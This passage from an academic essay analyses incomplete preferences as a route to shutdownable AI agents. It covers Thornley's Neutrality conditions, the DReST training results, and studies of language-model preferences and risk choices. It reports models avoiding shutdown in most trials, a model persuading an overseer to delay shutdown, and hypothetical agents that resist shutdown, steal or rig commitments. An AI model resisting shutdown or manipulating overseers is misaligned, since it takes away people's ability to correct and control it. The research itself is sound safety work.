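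A second theorem links such preferences to behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six conditions, which include transitivity, backward induction, and indifference to tampering with the button except for its consequences. Under these conditions, an agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the pressing, and tries to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with it.

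### A gap between every two run lengths

Thornley's condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length runs but none between runs of different lengths. The money-making agent can still prefer a long run that makes $2 to an equally long run that makes $1, but it has no preference between either of these and any short run. The first theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences are incomplete.

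"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

This gap is wider than the one in the rescue case, which closes once the smaller group grows to a thousand. Under POST, no improvement is large enough to close the gap, so a short run that earns a cent and a long run that earns a billion dollars remain unranked.

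The gaps that dominance leaves depend on the odds and payoffs the agent faces, whereas under POST the designer chooses where the gaps go and puts them between outcomes the agent could otherwise compare easily.

### Refusing to pay for a later shutdown

Real agents choose between actions with uncertain results, so they need a rule for prospects as well as for known runs. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting costs one paperclip in the first step but makes a second step much more likely:

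| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. But for any given shutdown time, the agent has one more paperclip if it allowed shutdown than if it resisted.

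Thornley's earlier *Timestep Dominance Principle* builds on this observation. One option timestep-dominates another if its expected total conditional on shutdown is at least as high for every possible shutdown time and higher for at least one. An agent that follows the principle prefers the timestep-dominant option, so it allows shutdown here. The later condition, *Neutrality*, works the same way but uses the agent's own preferences between same-length prospects instead of expected totals. Roughly, a neutral agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between run lengths.

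Stochastic dominance offers no such protection. Allowing shutdown gives a better chance of at least one paperclip (1 against 0.9) and of three (0.1 against 0), but resisting gives a better chance of at least two (0.9 against 0.1). Neither option dominates, so an agent that only avoids dominated options may resist. If it could resist without giving up any paperclips, it would have to, because a 0.9 chance of three paperclips (otherwise one) dominates a 0.1 chance of three (otherwise one).

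### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley derives Neutrality in two steps. The first extends POST to prospects, so that the agent has preferences only between prospects that give some chance to exactly the same run lengths. This extension follows from POST and three further conditions, including Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson's job candidate example gives a reason to reject. But trainers could also aim for the extension directly, in which case the argument doesn't need Negative Dominance.

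The second step assumes that an agent with no preference between several prospects won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Neutrality follows if the agent treats run lengths the same way.

The argument relies heavily on this assumption, which the choice rules from earlier cases don't imply. Suppose one completion of the paperclip agent's preferences adds a bonus of b paperclips to any run that lasts two steps. Resisting then has higher expected utility than allowing shutdown if b is above −0.75, and lower if b is below −0.75. Since each option is best under some completion, prospectism permits either, even for an agent that satisfies POST.

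Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents not to pay for such shifts. First, if you let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could have named a flavour, it would be strange to pay to bias it on Tuesday, when you can't name one. Second, training should discourage such payments, since nobody wants a coffee-fetching agent to pay the barista extra for a particular one of two identical cups. The second reason is less convincing for shutdown, because the user of a money-making agent may care a great deal about how long it runs, so ordinary training could reward the agent for paying to run longer.

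Getting from Neutrality to accepting shutdown requires two more assumptions. The first is that resisting nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. The second is that every option leaves some chance of every run length. If resisting made a long run certain and allowing shutdown made a short one certain, the agent would have no preference between them and would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives a run length zero probability, because if it did, no later evidence could persuade it that it had been wrong.

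### Neutrality+

Neutrality alone leaves too many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 in the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes first, and investing is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't rank them. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. If X and Y give some chance to the same finite set of run lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

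Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), summing over the run lengths l.

X_l is what X offers conditional on a run of length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for prospects of that length. An expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length given that it chooses X. A neutral+ agent leaves these probabilities out, so it acts as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down. If a dollar counts equally in both lengths, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 2.

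Trainers can use pairs of gambles to set how much the agent values a dollar in a short run relative to a long one. One gamble gives an even chance of a short run that earns $1 or a long run that earns nothing. The other gives an even chance of a short run that earns nothing or a long run that earns $1. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, it values a dollar equally in both lengths. This is compatible with POST because both gambles include the same run lengths.

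The proof of Neutrality+ moves utility from one length to another. In the investment example, it uses a prospect with an even chance of each length, worth 0 in a short run and 2.5 in a long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to this prospect. On the common scale, the agent is indifferent between this prospect and one that moves 1.25 from the long run to the short one, leaving 1.25 in each. By Neutrality, the agent prefers this second prospect to taking the dollar. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

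As Thornley points out, Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over prospects with the same possible run lengths. If the agent faces only such prospects in deployment, its preferences will have no gaps in practice. The gaps appear in the choices it faces in training, and they shape the ranking it uses later. An agent that follows stochastic dominance alone still has gaps in its preferences in deployment.

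Leaving out the probabilities also prevents the agent from responding sensibly to news about shutdown. If the chance of an early shutdown rises from 1 to 99 percent, investing still scores 3 and taking the dollar still scores 2, although investing now earns only three cents on average. Trainers can give short runs more weight, but the agent will then be too impatient when an early shutdown is unlikely.

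### When neutral agents still cause trouble

A neutral agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. People can guard against this by having several ways to turn the agent off.

The case is harder if the agent treats successful resistance as a sign of its own power. Suppose it expects to make ten paperclips instead of two if it resists and the run continues. With equal weights, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so a neutral+ agent resists. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, because continuing to run after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of its power. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises the chance of a longer run by only 0.0001.

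Agents can also *manage the news*. Suppose an agent earns $1 in each of two steps, and a coin toss will decide whether a third step would earn $3 or nothing. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the result is good. The robot makes long runs more common when the result is good, which raises the expected total conditional on a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33 without improving the result of the toss. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so uses no resources. Thornley replies that such commitments do use resources, and that an agent that can't commit itself in advance has no reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown after the toss.

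Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally and have a 99 percent chance of continuing to run, or steal $2 and have a 1 percent chance of continuing. Either way, it earns another $100 if it continues. However long the agent runs, it earns a dollar more by stealing, so it steals, which earns its user an average of $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but notes that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

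### Rewarding agents for varying the run length

An ordinary reward function usually teaches an agent to choose one run length consistently. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested an alternative called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and its reward falls when it repeats a run length. In the i-th game, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

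λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier games in the series with the same run length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the shorter of two lengths in each of the first four games. In the fifth game, another short run multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a long run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23.

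The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward does this, provided the series has more than one game.

Each agent gets two scores. The *neutrality* score is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. The *usefulness* score is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

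In Thornley and colleagues' main gridworld, a game lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 games each. The ordinary agents scored 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality, while the DReST agents scored 0.90 and 0.99.

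The usefulness scores are close partly because they don't count what the agent gives up by choosing a short game. An agent that always presses the button can collect 3 per game, while one that presses it half the time can average only 2.5.

To divide by m, trainers must know how much an agent could achieve in each run length, and outside a gridworld they often won't. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. Rough estimates of m may therefore be good enough.

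### Tests on new tasks

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to situations outside the agents' training. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices. Each choice offered a better and a worse short run, and a better and a worse long run. The 500 test questions had the same format but involved different kinds of task.

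The table compares the DReST networks with networks trained on an ordinary reward, and the fine-tuned language models with the same models before fine-tuning.

| | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
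| Llama | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

Cullen and colleagues didn't expect DReST to improve usefulness in the new gridworlds, but it did. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, so random choices may have kept the DReST agents from learning those gridworlds too closely.

Another 500 questions resembled the paperclip example. These were a harder test because the training choices had involved no uncertainty. In each question, the language model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible run length. Doing so raised its expected score.

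| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

These results support the step from POST to Neutrality, which had previously rested on arguments like the one about ice cream. But Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero. An agent with a 30 percent chance of paying at each of ten independent opportunities has a 97 percent chance of paying at least once. Always using the model's most likely answer would have prevented nearly all payments in the test.

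The two language models may also have learned different things. In control questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score conditional on each run length, was close to evenly split when it left those scores unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered them, as Neutrality predicts. The fine-tuned Llama model tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so was better on every measure, so it may have learned to avoid tampering with shutdown rather than to ignore the run length.

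In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model a chance to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The DReST version did so in 47 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the ordinary version.

### What neutrality costs the user

Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce an agent's performance by an unlimited amount. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, however much the extra coins are worth. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields n, the neutral agent collects an average of (n − 1)/2 fewer coins per game than the ordinary one.

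That is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects. The proportional loss can be much larger when the agent has to pay to change the odds. A neutral agent won't give up one coin to raise the chance of a long run from 0.01 to 0.99, even if a long run yields a million coins.

Neutrality can even require an agent to choose a stochastically dominated option. Suppose a short run earns the user $1 whatever the agent does. If the agent leaves shutdown alone, it has a 0.1 chance of a long run, which earns $10 with probability 0.5 and $2 otherwise. If it puts some effort into delaying shutdown, the chance of a long run rises to 0.9, but the chance that a long run earns $10 falls to 0.4.

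| Chance of earning at least | $1 | $2 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Delay shutdown | 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Delaying shutdown dominates leaving it alone, so every user who cares only about having more money would want the agent to delay it. The neutral agent leaves shutdown alone because leaving it alone is just as good in a short run and better in a long one. The agent isn't choosing a dominated option by its own preferences, since it doesn't rank long runs against short ones, but the user does rank them and bears the loss.

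Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that paying is a waste of money whether or not they end up in jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison to someone who refuses to pay for protection that would make damage to their car much less likely. That person prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making the same mistake.

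This defends the agent's reasoning but doesn't reduce the user's loss. A better answer is that people decide when to press the button, so a user who wants a longer run can usually let the agent continue. Neutral agents can also take care to avoid other kinds of harm. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, which doesn't include getting hit by a car, so a neutral robot can still have good reason to wait before crossing a road. The loss is most serious when people shut down an agent they should have left running, or when a reckless agent provokes them into shutting it down. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

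### Whether agents would resist without it

Whether neutrality is worthwhile despite this drawback depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that it is hard to build competent agents that shut down on request when they would otherwise cause a catastrophe. The second theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down could give an agent evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind ignoring it.

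The experimental evidence is limited. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The most emphatic instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stopped three models from resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply.

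Thorstad is right that results from one harmless task given to models from 2025 are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a catastrophe. But Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case agents don't learn to do what people want and don't learn a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The dog comparison assumes that the agent already cares about people's wishes, so it doesn't show that a backup is unnecessary. Thorstad's objection about POST's drawback for the user is stronger, because the drawback remains even if the first two defences work.

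### When the user's preferences have gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue that safe AI must handle incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the people it helps. They study *assistance games*, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's utility but must learn it from the human's choices. The robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may switch it off. They prove that the robot always defers to a fully rational human. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot must account for its uncertainty about the human's utility, or it may stop deferring.

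Trainers of language models often ask people to pick the better of two answers, even when the people can't compare them. Someone who has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that learns from these choices will treat them as irrational if it assumes that everyone has complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues therefore represent a person by several utility functions and allow more than one answer to be acceptable, using rules that include maximality and E-admissibility. Their approach is meant to learn gaps that already exist in a person's preferences, whereas training under POST creates gaps in the agent's preferences that its user may not share.

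Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem with *lexical priority* rather than gaps. No amount of success at the task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. The robot should prefer shutting down if the human asks for it, and carrying on if the human asks for that. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. Lexical priority could also make an agent too cautious, because an agent that applied it to probabilities would abandon its entire task for even a tiny increase in the chance of complying with a shutdown instruction. Neutrality has the opposite weakness, since an agent that is only neutral has no reason to give up anything to repair a broken shutdown button.

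## What fills the gap in an AI agent: self-completion, training and measured choices

Thornley wants trainers to deliberately put gaps into an agent's preferences. An agent that follows only stochastic dominance has gaps wherever two options' curves cross, and something else has to determine what it chooses there. One possibility is that the agent fills the gaps itself, because it does better with complete preferences.

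### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for this possibility in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), reversing a view Wentworth had published four years earlier. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents* with complete preferences. The committee accepts a trade only if every member prefers it. By the unanimity theorem, an agent that follows dominance alone is like a committee with one member for every attitude to risk.

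In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the committee is the two of them, sharing a pizza:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David will get three offers to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

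Before the offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. If both gave up those vetoes outright, anchovy might become more or less likely, which would suit one of them better than the other. So they decide at random, once, whether to drop each veto, with probabilities that keep anchovy exactly as likely as before.

Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The right probabilities are then 1 for John's veto and 7/9 for David's:

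| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract's only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both of them want.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if they rank B above A but leave some third option C unranked against both. They argue that a contract like this one can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences, and that a utility function can represent any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. An agent that can commit itself would therefore become a utility maximizer. Dominance gives strongly incomplete preferences in the rescue case, because it ranks the thousand above the 999 but ranks neither against the ten.

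Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list its weak points. The members must expect the same offers, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. The example also assumes that the pair can swap whatever they have for the new pizza. If each offer were for a particular swap, they might want a mushroom pizza only because they could later trade it to vegetarians for sausage. Its value would then change as time ran out or news arrived, so they would need to commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking. Finally, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could look ahead instead.

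The last point matters most, because the loss comes from refusing every trade that lacks unanimous support. This policy of keeping the default also made the forgetful agent in the money-pump case miss improvements. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires, would see that refusing these trades is worse than following the contract, so it would never adopt that plan and doesn't need a contract.

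But it may still act like a utility maximizer. The contract is the best plan for a single agent whose utility is twice David's plus John's, which gives 4 for mushroom, 7 each for pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 for sausage. More generally, if an agent with finitely many subagents can randomize between plans, every plan that can't be improved for all of them maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. So when the agent knows its decision tree, the two sides largely agree about what it will do, but disagree about whether its preferences are still incomplete when it acts.

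### When gaps shrink

Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent may still pick. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers how far this shrinking can go.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the tree, because it could have picked any plan that was permissible at the start. Petersen also proves that the choice among the originally permissible outcomes stays open if the agent meets unforeseen choice points that lead only to outcomes it already knew about. Trammelling does occur when new outcomes turn up. For example, an agent that gave up the thousand for the ten, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to try for the 999, must refuse even though it has no preference either way.

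Petersen proves a limit on this last kind. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, with a full ranking inside each class and no preferences between classes. However many choices the agent faces, it stays free to choose the best option in each class, so it always has at least as many options open to it as there are classes. For example, an agent that can shut down after one, two or three steps and cares only about coins stays free to choose between the best one-step, two-step and three-step runs.

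The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an agent that follows dominance, because the agent's options don't fall into separate classes. A 0.5 chance of saving ten people is worse than both a 0.51 chance of saving ten and a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand, so all three would have to be in the same class. But dominance doesn't rank the last two against each other.

The guarantee is also weak for the agents Thornley has in mind. Thornley assumes that every option they face in deployment leaves some chance of every run length, which puts all their options in one class. The theorem then guarantees only that a single option stays open. If these agents are safe, they are safe because they ignore the probabilities of different run lengths, as Neutrality requires.

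Wentworth's reply to Petersen was also about shutdown. An agent might pick at random between a plan on which people press the shutdown button and one on which they don't, then defend that plan against interference. Wentworth also worried that the subagents would trade. One that cares about long runs and one that cares about short runs could agree to prevent shutdown when a long run would go especially well and to cause it when a short run would go especially well. The robot in the previous case, which resists shutdown only after a good coin toss, works much the same way.

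Petersen answered that a single agent with gaps in its preferences need not behave like negotiating subagents, and that Thornley's further conditions determine what the agent does about the shutdown button. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under both those conditions and the planning rule. Wentworth accepted that if a capable agent could keep a gap that showed in its behaviour, this would get around the main obstacle to solving the shutdown problem.

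### Do language models have gaps?

Training shapes an agent's preferences before the agent can change them itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, to which it had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average value and some random variation.

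More capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer cyclic preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The value these models put on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When they could answer freely, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

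The low rate of cycles limits how often a model can be filling gaps at random. Suppose a model ranks B above A, has no preference between C and either of them, and tosses a coin to settle each gap. It will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If fewer than 1 percent of triples are cycles, no more than about 4 percent can contain a pair of gaps that the model fills at random. But a model that always filled its gaps in the same way would produce no cycles, so the low rate doesn't show that there are no gaps.

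Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive choices as a sign of more complete preferences. If a model is still indecisive, their method can't show whether the cause is a gap or indifference, because both produce answers close to 50–50. They argue for indifference with an example. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. At $10,000 it always chose the money, and at $1,000 it always chose the car. But this is a very coarse version of the small-improvement test. An indifferent model should choose the money at $3,001, while one with a gap might show no consistent preference anywhere from $1,500 to $9,000.

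Smaller steps alone wouldn't settle the matter either. In a later experiment, Buchanan and Foster (2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, which were sometimes identical. When they were, GPT-4o picked the same label almost every time. This can't reflect a preferential gap, because nobody can have one between an option and itself. A habit of picking one label could therefore hide a small preference and look like a gap.

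Studies of newer models disagree about whether a single ranking can describe a model's preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four subject areas. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and area. However, as the title suggests, preferences that predict a model's answers may have little effect as incentives.

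Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a different conclusion about seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They made the models choose between all pairs of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. In one task, the model had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

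If all a model's inconsistency were random noise around one ranking, and the noise were the same for every item, its choices would satisfy a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found violations that this kind of noise couldn't explain, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows such violations because it lets some outcomes have noisier values than others, so this finding doesn't refute it. But the utility model doesn't allow cycles like the one with the athlete if they persist over many repetitions.

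Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, which treats each AI model as drawing one of several complete rankings before each answer. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings look like the completions of an incomplete preference, with one picked at random each time. But the effective number was also high, at 4.5, for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer. Several rankings may therefore indicate confusion rather than conflicting values.

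Letting models decline to choose is a more direct method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave them moral dilemmas and let them answer with either action, "Equal", or "Depends". The last two answers nominally separate indifference from indecision, although "Depends" could also mean that the model needs more information. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and found that models did so more often when they reasoned before answering. A model fails its completeness test if it answers "incomparable" or if its choice changes with the order of the options, so a low score could come from a gap in the model's preferences or from a tendency to choose the first option.

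### Which gambles they take

Stochastic dominance never ranks a gamble against a sure sum that lies between its best and worst payoffs. Language models often choose between such options, and their choices are not arbitrary. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) recorded how often several models took a gamble over a sure option. In trials where both options had the same average payoff, for example, a model might choose between an even chance of a prize and half the prize for certain.

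| Model | Gamble has higher average | Equal averages | Gamble has lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 38.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 26.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 22.7% | 21.2% |

Most of these models come close to maximizing expected value and tend to choose the sure option when its value equals the gamble's average. This tendency is less stable than their other choices. In another version of the task, GPT-5 nano took 44 percent of these equal-average gambles instead of 14 percent, while its other choices hardly changed.

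Buchanan and Foster estimated how much average return each of their 12 models would give up to reduce risk. All were risk-averse, but the estimates differed by a factor of almost four. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another has an average return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent. On these estimates, GPT-4o leans towards the first and GPT-4o mini towards the second. An investor who switched from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini would get a riskier portfolio without asking for one.

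Whether a language model is risk-averse or risk-seeking may also depend on the task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of choice under risk to a different task and found that GPT and Gemini were risk-averse, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking.

Buchanan and Foster also report that every model respected dominance perfectly, but by dominance they mean a higher average return with less risk, which is closer to the mean-variance rule of the stock studies than to first-order dominance. For example, if returns are normally distributed, a portfolio with an 8 percent average and a 10 percent standard deviation doesn't first-order dominate one with a 6 percent average and a 20 percent standard deviation, because the second is about eight times as likely to return more than 30 percent. The perfect scores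 are therefore evidence that models have preferences between options that first-order dominance doesn't rank, but they don't test whether models ever choose a first-order dominated option.

Tak and colleagues give an example in which a prompt leads a model to choose a dominated option. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, whether it is morally better to save one life for sure or to save five lives with probability 0.25 and three otherwise. The second option saves more people whatever happens. When prompted to act frightened, the model calculated that the second option saves 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first because a frightened person would want certainty. When prompted to act angry, it chose the second. This is a single answer from a small model, but it shows that a prompt can override dominance as well as fill the gaps that dominance leaves.

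In choices about money, the same model followed expected value almost exactly when it had no emotional prompt. A fear prompt made it refuse nearly every gamble, and an anger prompt made it take some gambles with a lower expected value than the sure sum.

### The specification gap

These results support a worry about giving an artificial agent a permissive rule. If a designer requires only that the agent avoid dominated options, most of its risky choices will depend on training data, a stray phrase in a prompt or the random sampling of an answer, rather than on the designer's decision. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster point out that when people delegate to a model, they can't tell it in advance how to make every trade-off it will meet. When the instructions don't cover a trade-off, the model's choice depends on its default attitude to risk.

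Dominance does not make that default cautious. Suppose an agent manages the water supply of a town with 10,001 residents. It can guarantee clean water for 10,000 of them, or attempt a repair that supplies everyone with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the whole town without water. Dominance permits the repair, because only the repair has any chance of supplying the last resident. In general, if one option has a higher best payoff than all the others, no other option can dominate it, however likely it is to end in disaster. The option with the highest worst payoff cannot be dominated either, so the permitted set can contain both the most reckless option and the most cautious one.

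Choosing at random from that set doesn't help. If the menu contains the safe plan and nine different repairs with these odds, an agent that picks each with equal probability has an 89 percent chance of leaving the town without water. Background uncertainty would usually rule the repairs out, but not for an agent that cares only about a number that can't fall below zero, as the mayor in the flood does. Second-order dominance also rules them out, but only because it assumes risk aversion, which the designer would have to add.

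As in the rescue case, expected utility theory has the same gap until someone chooses a utility function, so the worry is about missing instructions rather than incomplete preferences as such. A designer can also fill the gap. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its choices matched both targets closely. But the designer has to notice the gap first, and it is easy to miss when a model answers confidently.

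### Room for instructions

The opposite view is that an agent should leave some choices open so that people can make them. An agent that finds two plans permissible has no reason to argue for one or to work around anyone who picks the other, as it would if it strongly preferred one. Thornley applies this idea to shutdown and argues that gaps of the right kind are possible, that trainers can create them, and that a capable agent can keep them.

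Some evidence from Mazeika and colleagues also supports this. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. The more capable the model, the less it liked reversals of its strongest preferences. The most capable models also had the most complete and consistent preferences. But capable models differ from weaker ones in many other ways, and Mazeika and colleagues stress that disliking such a future isn't the same as resisting the change.

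An agent with no preference between two plans is free to ignore a person who asks for one of them. It will follow the request reliably only if it also gives weight to what people ask, and an agent that gives enough weight to requests will follow them even if its preferences are complete. The gap in preferences only removes a motive for resistance, and only when neither option dominates the other. An agent that follows dominance still has a motive to resist an instruction to take a dominated option.

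An agent also won't use its freedom to choose unless it notices that a choice is open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice this when reasoning about other people's preferences. They told four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, how someone ranks single items, then asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some pairs, the ranking didn't settle the answer because neither bundle was at least as good as the other when compared item by item. These pairs are similar in structure to two prospects whose curves cross.

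All four models answered almost every such question by picking the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained 20 items. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Letting them answer that there wasn't enough information helped on some tasks. In a related task, this option made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting questions the ranking didn't settle, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it even when the ranking did settle the answer.

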